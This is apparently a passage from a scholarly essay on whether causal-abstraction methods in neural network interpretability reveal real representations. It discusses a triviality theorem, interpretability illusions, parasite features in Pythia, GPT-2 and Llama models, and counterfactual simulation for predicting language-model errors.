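1. **Countable inputs.** We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
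2. **No lost information.** Different inputs always put each layer into different states.
3. **Reachable outputs.** For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer leads to that output.
4. **Enough room.** We can give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and still have a coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. **A solved task.** The network gives the right answer for every input.

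If all five conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some reversible recoding of each layer makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The result covers interchange interventions, including those that take their values from runs that already include an intervention.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The first holds for all texts of finite length and for all images of a given size. The second is less certain because units that turn negative sums into zero can discard information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely keeps all the information about its input if its units can take any real value. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies because some words may never be the most likely output, but this seems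 to be rare.

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates the second assumption. Its first layer responds only to differences, so it enters the same state for two diamonds as for two squares. The rival circuit's first comparison is between the first shape and the first face. When both faces are smiles, this comparison gives one result for two diamonds and the opposite result for two squares. No recoding of the network's first layer, however complex, can recover a distinction the layer has lost. Losing information therefore limits which algorithms we can map onto a network, and the theorem applies only to networks that preserve all of it.

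### How the proof works

We can illustrate the proof with a network that computes hierarchical equality with two shapes and two expressions. Suppose the network keeps all the information about its sixteen inputs, and we want to find the three-gate circuit's B1 and B2 in one of the network's layers. We need three coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and one extra.

Each of the sixteen inputs puts the layer into a different state, so we can recode the state for input 1 as (1, 1, 1), the state for input 2 as (2, 2, 2), and so on. Every coordinate then identifies the entire input.

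To read B2, we take the number in its coordinate and look it up in a table that lists whether the faces match in the corresponding input. We read B1 the same way from a table for the shapes, and both readings are always right.

Suppose input 1 is two diamonds, a smile and a frown, and input 2 is a diamond, a square and two smiles. If we run input 1 but give B2 its value from input 2, we get the mixed code (1, 2, 1). No input produces this code, so we haven't yet decided which state of the layer it stands for. Sixteen inputs and three coordinates give 4,096 possible codes, of which 4,080 are mixed.

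We next assign a state of the layer to each mixed code. The code (1, 2, 1), for example, determines the algorithm's answer. The shapes match in input 1 and the faces match in input 2, so the three-gate circuit outputs "yes". We therefore assign this code a state that no input produces and that leads the rest of the network to output "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Tiny changes to that state don't alter the output, so uncountably many nearby states also lead to "yes". This lets us give each mixed code a different state, which keeps the recoding reversible.

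If the algorithm has variables in later layers, we treat the states our interventions produced as extra runs, number them too, and repeat the same steps. The spare coordinate preserves the record of earlier variables. Without interventions, the answers are right because the network already solves the task.

Every interchange intervention now gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. But suppose we had wanted to find the rival circuit, which compares the first shape with the first face and the second shape with the second face. We could have used exactly the same codes:

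| Run | Code | Three-gate circuit's answer | Rival circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 1, 1) | no | no |
| Input 2 | (2, 2, 2) | no | no |
| Input 1, with the second comparison from input 2 | (1, 2, 1) | yes | no |

To find the rival, we only have to assign (1, 2, 1) to a state that leads to "no" instead. The network and what it does with each of its states are the same in both cases. The only difference is which unused state we chose. We had to run the algorithm ourselves to make that choice, so this is a clear case of what Cummins warned against, in which the interpreter does the computation that the system was supposed to do.

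The proof resembles Chalmers's repair of Putnam's second result. A layer that loses no information is an input memory, and in both cases we read the memory and work out what the algorithm would have done. The network doesn't need to grow, even to hold records that explode as Chalmers's do, because a real number has infinitely many digits and a single coordinate can in principle hold a record of any length.

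Actual computers can't store such numbers. A 32-bit coordinate can take about four billion values, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word prompts. The proof therefore strictly applies only to an idealised network, but the problem remains because we could give each variable many coordinates instead of one.

### Any algorithm for the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* summarises its result as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm". The theorem is narrower, because its fifth assumption is that the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm. A network that judges hierarchical equality therefore doesn't implement an algorithm for adding two numbers. This makes the theorem closer to Putnam's claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs than to his claim about rocks. The paper also reports experiments in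 which flexible recodings fitted algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task, but those results concern how well a recoding scores on a sample of interventions.

This restriction is of limited help, because many different algorithms can perform the same task. For example, an algorithm could first compute any yes-or-no property of the input, Q, such as whether the first shape is a diamond. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, it could then compute a second variable, P, which is 1 if Q equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. It would output "yes" if P equals Q and "no" otherwise. This algorithm always gives the correct answer, and Q makes a difference to its output, because changing Q while holding P fixed reverses the answer.

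Q therefore meets Harding's criteria within this algorithm. If the network meets the theorem's assumptions, it implements the algorithm. If implementation is also enough for content, some state of the network represents whether the first shape is a diamond. The same reasoning works for any other property of the input, so a language model that reliably detected spam would represent whether each email had an odd number of letters, and would use this information to classify the email.

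These contents would also be useless for comparing networks. One network might solve the task by comparing the objects in each pair, and another by looking up the answer in a table. If both satisfied the assumptions, both would implement every algorithm for the task that fitted inside them, so they could have all the same contents. Putnam similarly concluded that if any system with the right behaviour has the right functional organisation, then a theory that defines mental states by functional organisation reduces to one that defines them by behaviour.

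The theorem also undermines the claim that we can use an algorithm to locate a network's variables. We chose the layer for B1 and B2 before looking at how the network worked, and any layer with enough room would have worked. An algorithm can help us locate variables only if the search for them could fail in some places, as the search with rotations did in the later layers of the equality network.

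This result is different from the more ordinary fact that one system can run several algorithms. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Some of this variety is harmless. Two algorithms may describe a network at different levels of detail, as with the hand-built network, or a network may hold two copies of the same variable, as Alpaca seemed to do.

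Chalmers makes the same point about computers, which often run several programs at once. He accepts that a single system could even implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, and would then have two minds. Shagrir thinks such cases count against the thesis that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Whoever is right about minds, having several algorithms is a problem for content only when they are incompatible accounts of how the network reaches its answers. The three-gate circuit and its rival are incompatible in this way, and the theorem allows both.

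### Implementation as a guarantee of control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, saying that a network implements an algorithm means that the algorithm can serve as a guide to controlling the network. On this view, the proof gives a method for building the controls. The recoding matches each change in the algorithm to an intervention on the network, and with these interventions we can get every result that the algorithm predicts. The interventions are also modular, so we can change one variable without disturbing the others.

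Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the triviality theorem with a family of results that researchers usually welcome. The best known is in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. According to such theorems, if an agent behaves successfully, something inside it must correspond to the structure of its task. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at a steady temperature must be in different states when the room is cold and when it is warm. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that these theorems do not restrict the mapping between the agent's states and that structure, or show how the agent represents anything. If we think the triviality theorem shows little about what a network represents, we should be equally careful about concluding from a regulator theorem that an agent has a model of its world.

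We do control the output, but the algorithm contributes very little to that control. Anyone who can put a layer into any state, and who knows what output each state leads to, can already make the network produce whichever output they like. The recoding adds a label to each state. Putting the layer into a state that leads to "yes" counts as "making the faces match" under the three-gate labels, but another algorithm's labels could describe the same intervention as "making the first shape a diamond". Being able to produce the output is therefore no evidence for either label.

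Geiger, Harding and Icard don't dispute this. They hold that many true claims of implementation explain little, and that representations "understood purely through their causal role" aren't enough to explain behaviour we haven't yet observed. This lets them keep their definition of implementation, but it weakens the link between implementation and content. They had suggested that a part of a network inherits B2's content just by standing in the right causal relations. If every reversible recoding can establish those relations, something else must determine which of the inherited contents belong in an explanation.

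### Requiring a natural mapping

One could instead restrict the recodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal to require that an implementation use natural physical states rather than arbitrary collections such as "s₁, s₃ or s₅". Chalmers considers this reply to Putnam but does not adopt it. He doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could exclude the arbitrary collections, and he thinks we need such a distinction if having a mind is to be an objective matter.

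Chalmers's requirement that each component of the automaton's state correspond to a distinct physical region would block the proof, since each recoded coordinate depends on the whole layer. He warned that if an arbitrary global mapping can determine the value of each component, dividing the automaton into parts puts no extra constraint on the system. But the same requirement would exclude the tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, because each of its units mixes both inputs. It would also exclude most of what researchers have found in trained networks. Chalmers allowed that his condition might be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move the value of a single variable from one physical location to another.

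His suggestion about uniform mechanisms is more promising. In the tiny network, a single rotation predicts the effect of every swap, while in the proof we assign 4,080 mixed codes one at a time. A programmer could replace that list with a short instruction to calculate the algorithm's answer and find a spare state that produces it, but this instruction contains the whole algorithm, whereas a rotation can't compare two faces.

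The two kinds of recoding also lead to different states. Swapping B2 in the hand-built network always puts the layer in a state that some other input would have produced, whereas every mixed code in the proof stands for a state that no input produces. The network's response to such a state plays no part in its ordinary successes, so it is odd to use that response as evidence of how the network normally works. This difference is not a complete test, however, because the D-circuit has no part that compares the faces, yet the suspicious interventions on it lead only to combinations of D1 and D2 that also occur naturally.

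There may be no exact boundary between the mappings we should allow and those we shouldn't. If we allow only rotations, we miss the small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as a magnitude, but the theorem applies if we allow every mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that we have no principled way to trade a recoding's complexity against its accuracy, and compares this to the unresolved argument about how powerful a probe should be. We can still reject the recoding in the proof without an exact boundary, just as we can reject a probe that has memorised every answer.

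### Whether content or computation comes first

Other philosophers would use content to choose among the algorithms. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla for similar proposals. If we already knew that a state of a network represented whether the faces match, we could reject the rival circuit, since neither of its intermediate variables has that content.

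In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo argues that a theory that uses representation to define computation can't also use computation to explain representation, because that would be circular. The view that B2 gets its content from its place in an algorithm faces this problem, because we would need to know B2's content already to identify the algorithm. Coelho Mollo notes that some philosophers try to define computation and representation together, which he finds more promising than defining computation by representation alone.

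We can't remove the circularity by using only the contents of the inputs and outputs, which the causal-role view takes for granted anyway, because the theorem already holds these fixed. The three-gate circuit and its rival both take shapes and faces as inputs and give the same answers, so we can't use those contents to decide between them. We need an independent source of content for the states in the middle.

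Correlation can't provide the needed restriction on mappings, because the number in B2's coordinate in the proof correlates perfectly with whether the faces match, but just as well with every other property of the input. Shea's appeal to past success does better. Training feedback couldn't reward what the network does in states that never occurred, so the effects of those states can't help explain its success. His approach avoids the circularity, but it gives up the claim that causal role is sufficient for content.

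Coelho Mollo prefers to define computation first, without mentioning content. On the theory he adopts, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of computing, which it gets from natural selection, learning or design. Computing means transforming physical states by rules that depend on only some of the ways those states can vary. Rocks and walls don't compute, because nothing selected or designed them to. The theory also allows for mistakes, since a defect or overload may cause a system to compute a different function from the one it should.

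Computation then limits what can count as a representation. Blood vessels in the brain keep the neurons working but, as far as we know, play no part in the computation. Coelho Mollo compares them to the fan and battery of a laptop. The vessels' states may carry plenty of information about what a person is doing, but they aren't candidates for representing it. He claims only that this limit narrows the candidates and makes some contents implausible, and he leaves the rest to a separate theory of content.

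A drawback of this view is that computation depends on history. Two physically identical systems could differ in whether they compute at all, as one of two identical coins could be a genuine euro and the other a fake. Coelho Mollo replies that history only helps determine which systems count as computers, and that their physical properties alone cause what they do, just as a ticket machine responds to a coin's weight and shape, not its origin. This reply doesn't answer the objection about accidental copies, which applies here as it did to Shea's theory.

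Functions of this kind also rule out rocks better than they rule out rival algorithms. A network trained on hierarchical equality has the function of giving the right answers, but the three-gate circuit and its rival both give them. To choose between the two, Coelho Mollo has to rely on the other half of his definition, which requires that the rules respond only to certain ways in which the physical states vary. This requirement fits the rotated network well, because its output unit responds only to one weighted sum of h₁ and h₂, and we can check this without first choosing an algorithm.

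## Control experiments that find variables the network does not use

The triviality theorem shows that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone would find it. If researchers' searches found only variables that networks use, the theorem would matter much less. Control experiments can check this by searching for an algorithm in a network that doesn't run it, much as Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels to find out how much a probe could learn by itself.

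### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes searches of this kind for the hierarchical equality task. The networks had three layers of 16 units, each object was a list of four random numbers, and the trained networks were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers tested the same three algorithms as Geiger, Wu and colleagues, but with three kinds of alignment map. One picks out individual units, and another rotates the layer's activity. The third is a small neural network made of reversible steps, so it can bend the activity space without losing information. In trained networks, the scores followed this pattern:

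| What the algorithm stores | Individual units | Rotation | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | generally the lowest scores | much lower in layer 3 than before | nearly perfect in every layer |
| Whether the first pair matches | generally the lowest scores | much lower in layer 3 than before | nearly perfect in every layer |
| Which object comes first | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

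Judging by the rotations, the network compares the objects early on, and the separate results are hard to find by the third layer. The non-linear maps find both comparisons in every layer, so we can't use them to locate where the network makes the comparisons.

The researchers then searched networks with random weights. Their most complex map scored over 80% in the first layer, even though an untrained network's answers are no better than chance. The accuracy after interventions comes from the map. If we recode a layer and decode it again without swapping anything, the answers stay at chance. After a swap, the map has to turn a new combination of values into a state of the layer, and it has been trained to produce states that lead to the right answer. The network needs only to have some states that lead to "yes" and others that lead to "no". The map can't have memorised the answers, because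 the test used random objects that were not in its training data, so it must have learned to compare objects in general.

The non-linear map's failure on the third algorithm is weak evidence that powerful maps are limited in what they can find. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it matched the algorithm on more than 99% of them. With 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on the cases it was training on. They conclude that the map was too small, not that the network had discarded the first object. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two put the network in the same state. The smallest distance between two inputs' first-layer states was about 0.0006 when both comparisons gave the same results and about 0.011 when they didn't. So the network keeps information about which objects it received, but in tiny differences between states. Geiger, Wu and colleagues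 had found no trace of the first object with a rotation, and these measurements suggest that such information can survive in a form that rotations miss.

### Names in language models

The same researchers searched language models for a variable that tracks the order of names. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The natural continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

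The experiment used four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet before training, a non-linear map matched the algorithm to all four perfectly. After training, the match was worse for the two smaller models, perhaps because their internal states had bunched together and become harder to distinguish.

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout its training, so we can compare the maps at different stages. The largest model began to manage the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before the model could do the task. Rotations approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance did. The researchers are inclined to conclude that the rotations were tracking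 what the model had learned, but say they can't turn this into a formal argument. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may do part of the task itself.

Testing with new names helped to distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with names that were not in the training sentences, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model, apparently because it had depended on particular names. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and a rotation also did reasonably well. This check works only if the map depends on something that the new cases lack, so it would not have exposed the map for untrained hierarchical equality networks, which already worked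 on new objects.

### Opening a path that the network leaves unused

Even a simple rotation can give the expected results by finding a direction that the network does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions in a layer's activity. The *disconnected* direction varies with the property of interest, but no later part of the network responds to it. The *dormant* direction could change the output but ordinarily stays constant. A direction halfway between them correlates with the property because of the disconnected direction and affects the output because of the dormant one.

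Their simplest example is a network that copies a number, x, using three units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 for every input. Suppose x is 1, and we set the halfway direction to the value it would have if x were 5. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5. If we swap h₃ instead, the units become (1, 0, 5), and the output is also 5. Interchange intervention accuracy is perfect in both cases, although h₁ and h₂ normally contribute nothing to the output.

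Makelov and colleagues also found examples in a trained model, GPT-2. One direction seemed to encode the order of the names in sentences like the one about Juana, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They found similar directions for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing a layer that doesn't store it, since the edit could activate an unused path. They do not reject the search method. Elsewhere in GPT-2, they used it to find a direction that does encode the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

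Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. Ordinary activity varies in many directions, including some that later steps ignore, and they see no reason why a real variable should exclude those directions. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later weights ignore and repeating the swap, and they regard the direction as suspect if the effect shrinks a lot. Wu and colleagues show that h₃ itself fails this test, because the output falls from 5 to 1.8.

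That result depends on whether we restore the direction's length after removing part of it. The removal shortens the direction, which weakens the swap. If we restore the length, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov's group did, the output returns to 5. (They say that this would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives a smaller loss.) The test still doesn't identify the suspect direction, because the halfway direction also gives 5 with its length restored. Without that step, the halfway direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. The criticism of the test is therefore right, at least for this network.

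Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where Makelov's group reported an illusion, interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, though the model itself was right 91.6% of the time. Makelov's group had instead measured how far a swap shifts the model's preference between the two names. Anyone who used accuracy would have concluded that the search had failed, which is a good reason to doubt that these directions would have misled anyone. This objection doesn't apply to the copying network, where accuracy is perfect.

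They describe that network differently. Let a be h₁ + h₂ and b be h₁ − h₂. Since a − b equals 2h₂, the output is a − b + h₃, which is x − x + x. On this description, swapping the halfway direction changes a real copy of x that another copy normally cancels out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent to their own. But they argue that, if it were the right one, nearly every layer of a certain kind between two communicating parts of a model would contain two variables that cancel perfectly, which they find implausible. The pair a and b is also open to the same objection as the two comparisons that cancel out in the recoded D-circuit.

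### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a wider class of false variables. They begin with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They imagine copying the model and adding one unit to the copy, whose value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the two models always behave the same way.

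Let g be the value of the extra unit, and let n be the quantity the model uses to choose the verb. The model chooses "are" when n is above 0. Suppose that n is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". If we replace the man's value along the direction halfway between g and n with the woman's, g rises from −1 to 0 and n rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model now continues with "are". We seem to have found a variable that detects the subject's gender and makes the verb plural, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

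A *parasite feature* joins a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. Unlike Makelov's disconnected direction, the first may be used elsewhere in the network, since a real model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she". The network may also regularly use the second. Wu and colleagues' defence therefore doesn't cover these cases, because the objection is now that the two directions are unrelated, not that later steps ignore them. Sutter and colleagues admit that this independence is hard to define for a network. They suggest that it is usually safe to assume it if the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, and if moving along the first direction doesn't affect the point at which the second changes the output.

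#### When a linear map can find one

Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features exist under fairly general conditions. With a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes a layer's activity as follows:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the direction in which the map reads the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it writes the result. In a general linear map, r and w can differ, so the map can read gender from g and write a change of any size to n. If the extra unit took the values −0.2 and 0.2, a swap along the halfway direction would raise n only from −0.5 to −0.3, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map could multiply the difference of 0.4 by 5 and raise n to 1.5.

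The amplification has a limit. Two masculine subjects might differ slightly in g, and if the map magnifies this difference too much, swapping one for the other will also change the verb. The theorem therefore requires the inputs in each class to be close together compared with the distance between the classes. More exactly, let *gap* be the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a threshold for steering, and let *spread* be the largest difference within a class along the separating direction. The condition is

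gap / spread > (largest ordinary steering value + steering threshold) / distance between the classes

When this holds, some degree of amplification works for every swap between classes and every swap within a class. The separating direction can even be at right angles to the steering direction.

Rotations have to read and write along the same direction, so they cannot amplify anything. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Half the distance between the classes must exceed the largest ordinary steering value plus the threshold, and the variation within each class must be small along both directions.

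Both theorems also require the network to give the algorithm's answer to every input, a condition the paper does not list. The requirement follows because replacing an input's value with itself changes nothing. The gender example fails this condition because the model continues "the woman" with "is". Some swaps change the verb as predicted, but no map can make this model implement the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Parasite features are a greater problem when the network does solve the task, because its ordinary answers then don't reveal them.

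#### Parasite features in trained models

Sutter and colleagues next looked for parasite features in trained language models. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activity, then stretches or skews two of the new coordinates. They intervened on one of those two coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues trained the map in Pythia-1b to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs and masculine subjects produce singular ones. Although the model has no such rule, swaps in many layers strongly shifted its preference between the verbs. Pure rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the best results for the two kinds of map were about equal, each changing the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 12. Rotations may therefore find parasite features too, though Sutter and colleagues leave open whether that happened here.

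No researcher would seriously propose this rule, but researchers had taken the next hypothesis seriously. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens column. Llama-3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a standard benchmark lists the carried 1 as a variable that the model might use. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map seemed to succeed. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked.

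To find out what the map did, the researchers moved the model's activity to points all over the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answers changed along the perpendicular diagonal. All the ordinary sums lay in a central area where moving the activity did not change the answer. The plane for gender and verbs in Pythia-1b had the same structure.

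They then repeated the analysis for a real rule, that verbs agree with their subjects in number. Here the ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced the correct verbs, and a single direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and steer the verb. This control shows that the right angles in the other two cases did not come from the map or from how the researchers drew the plane.

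The most convincing evidence against the carry variable is that the map can also be trained to give the carry absurd effects. Sutter and colleagues trained it so that changing the carry would change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to a total because of a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries in this way. In a similar experiment, they made Llama judge a review more positive or negative depending on whether its subject was entertainment or food, when only the adjectives should have mattered.

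They also removed the plane from the model's activity:

| Llama-3.1-8b | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| Intact | 99.1% |
| Without the plane that the map found | 98.8% |
| Without a random plane (average of ten) | 99.12% |

The loss is about three extra mistakes per thousand sums. That is slightly more than random planes usually caused, so the model may make some use of the plane, but it doesn't depend on it to add. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small loss is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof. They couldn't run the same test on the gender rule because the model never followed that rule. They also don't conclude that Llama has no variable for the carry. It might have one in a non-linear form that this map can't isolate.

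### States that arise only under intervention

Checking whether a swap puts the network in a state it could reach by itself might help exclude false variables. Satchel Grant and colleagues study this question in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant's group considers some departures from ordinary states harmless because later steps ignore the difference, and others "pernicious" because they activate something that the network's ordinary computation does not.

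The copying network has an example of each. No input produces (1, 0, 5), the result of swapping h₃, but this state is unusual only in its value of h₁, which the rest of the network does not use. No input produces (3, 2, 1) either, and this departure matters because h₂, which is normally always 0, now supplies most of the output.

This check can miss parasite features. If we swap the value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the model may enter a state that it also enters for "the men". The state is ordinary, but a person's gender would not normally cause the model to enter it. We therefore have to check how the network reached a state, as well as whether it ever reaches that state.

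### Whether a state's causes must produce its effects

A parasite feature has the causes we would expect of a real variable, since its value depends on the subject's gender or on whether there is a carry. It also has the expected effects when we manipulate it. But its causes and effects are not connected when the network runs normally. Dretske's photograph of a black horse, hung to cover a hole, lacks the same connection. Someone who thinks causal role is enough for content could try to make this connection part of the role.

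Whether the output suffers when we freeze or remove a state can be evidence about the state's role, but can't define it. In the copying network, if we hold a at 1 while x changes from 1 to 5, the output is 1 − 5 + 5, which is 1 instead of 5. This makes a appear essential, but the output is wrong only because the frozen a no longer cancels b. If we freeze both, the output is correct. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the whole plane, but removing a whole group can also mislead us. If a network has a spare copy of B2 that it uses only when the first is missing, removing the first changes nothing, even though the network was using it.

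A better test compares the swap with a real change in the input. When x changes from 1 to 5, the change reaches the output through h₃, while h₂ stays at 0. Swapping h₃ sends the same change through the same connection, but swapping a sends it through h₂. By this standard, h₃ has the causal role of a copy of x, and a does not.

A variable can meet the standard without having a unit of its own. In the tiny network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, copying the first rotated coordinate from the input (1, 1) to the input (0, 1) puts both units in exactly the state that (1, 1) produces, so the copy of x₁ passes. The variable for singular and plural subjects also passes, because real differences between the subjects already move the model's activity in the direction that changes the verb. The supposed carry variable fails because the swap changes the answer by moving the activity along one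 diagonal, while a real carry moves it along the other.

Wu and colleagues could object that this comparison favours one set of coordinates. If we describe the copying network with a and b, a real change in x does pass through a, and b cancels it. Neither description is mathematically better. But the network's weights connect particular units, and in many layers each unit applies its own non-linear function. This gives us a reason to prefer h₁ and h₂ to a and b, whichever algorithm we hope to find. The reason is weaker in parts of a language model where no function acts on each unit separately.

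Adding the requirement would change two of the three claims about B2, one more than the other. Causal role could still be enough for content, because what passes along a connection depends on how the network works now, not on its history. An accidental duplicate of the network would therefore pass or fail the requirement just as the original does. The claim that we can tell from an algorithm which parts are the variables would need more qualification. We could still use the algorithm to decide where to look, but we would need an independent description of the network's connections to check whether a candidate produces its effects in the right way.

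The requirement also gives us no grounds to deny that the D-circuit compares the two pairs separately and then combines the results. Changing the shapes from matching to different, with the faces unchanged, reverses both D1 and D2. The intervention that supposedly changes B1 has the same effect, and in both cases the change reaches the answer through D2. To reject this description of the circuit, we still need Cummins's rule that the system, not the interpretation, must do the computing.

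## Prediction of new behaviour as a test of representational claims

Nobody has turned Cummins's rule into a precise test, so it is hard to apply to cases less clear than the D-circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a different standard. In their view, a true claim that a system implements an algorithm gains explanatory value when it helps us predict what the system will do in situations we haven't observed.

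They doubt that we could ask for more than the control that implementation guarantees if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one moment. But we usually want to explain more. We see a small sample of what an agent does, we want to know how it will change with further learning, and the tasks that interest us are open-ended.

### From faces to arrows

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who has succeeded at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the three-gate algorithm, she only has to treat the two directions as values of A3 and A4. B2 will then register whether the arrows match, and the rest of the algorithm will work as before. If she fails with arrows, they conclude that the original test did not measure the general ability, and that B2 represents at best sameness within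 some limited domain, such as faces.

However, the child might fail with arrows because they never reach B2, even if B2 could compare any two things that did. B2 would still carry information only about faces, so the conclusion about its content would stand, but we shouldn't infer that the child has a special method for comparing faces. If she succeeds, she might be comparing arrows with a separate mechanism. To find out whether B2 compares both faces and arrows, we would need an interchange intervention across the two versions of the task. We could take B2's value from a trial with matching arrows, insert it into a trial with different faces, and check whether the answer reverses.

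Testing the three-gate circuit and the D-circuit on arrows can't distinguish them if "up" and "down" arrive as 1 and 0, because both circuits have handled those inputs before, but further learning may. Suppose we change the rule so that the answer is "yes" only if both pairs match, and we correct each circuit on one trial, with a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown. In the three-gate circuit, B1 and B2 are both 0 on this trial. If learning changes the last gate's response to that combination, it also corrects the other three inputs on which both pairs differ. If D2 looks up its answers in a table with sixteen rows, the same correction changes one row and leaves the answers to the other three inputs wrong. The two circuits implement the same algorithm by Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, but the algorithm predicts how only one of them will learn.

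### Predicting when a language model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to predict a language model's mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the algorithm but made the model less accurate.

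Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search on prompts that the model answers correctly to find a variable, such as the country in which a city lies.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record the variable's value.
3. Insert this value into several familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Check how reliably their answers change as the algorithm predicts. The more reliably they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt is right.

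Huang and colleagues compared this with two established methods. One measures confidence using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The other trains a linear probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, usually from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the best of four versions of the confidence method.

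| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Names of Chinese poets instead of common US names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Say whether a price is in a range | Lira instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name a city's country | Template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
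| Answer multiple-choice questions | An extra option that falsely says the answer is A | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passage from the books | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests on unfamiliar prompts, and its average improvement over earlier methods was about 14%. It had no such lead on familiar prompts, where the probe at the end of the prompt did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919), and confidence did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

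Confidence and simulation differ most clearly in a series of tests on cities. Each prompt contained two example cities from the same country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but simulation still scored 0.93.

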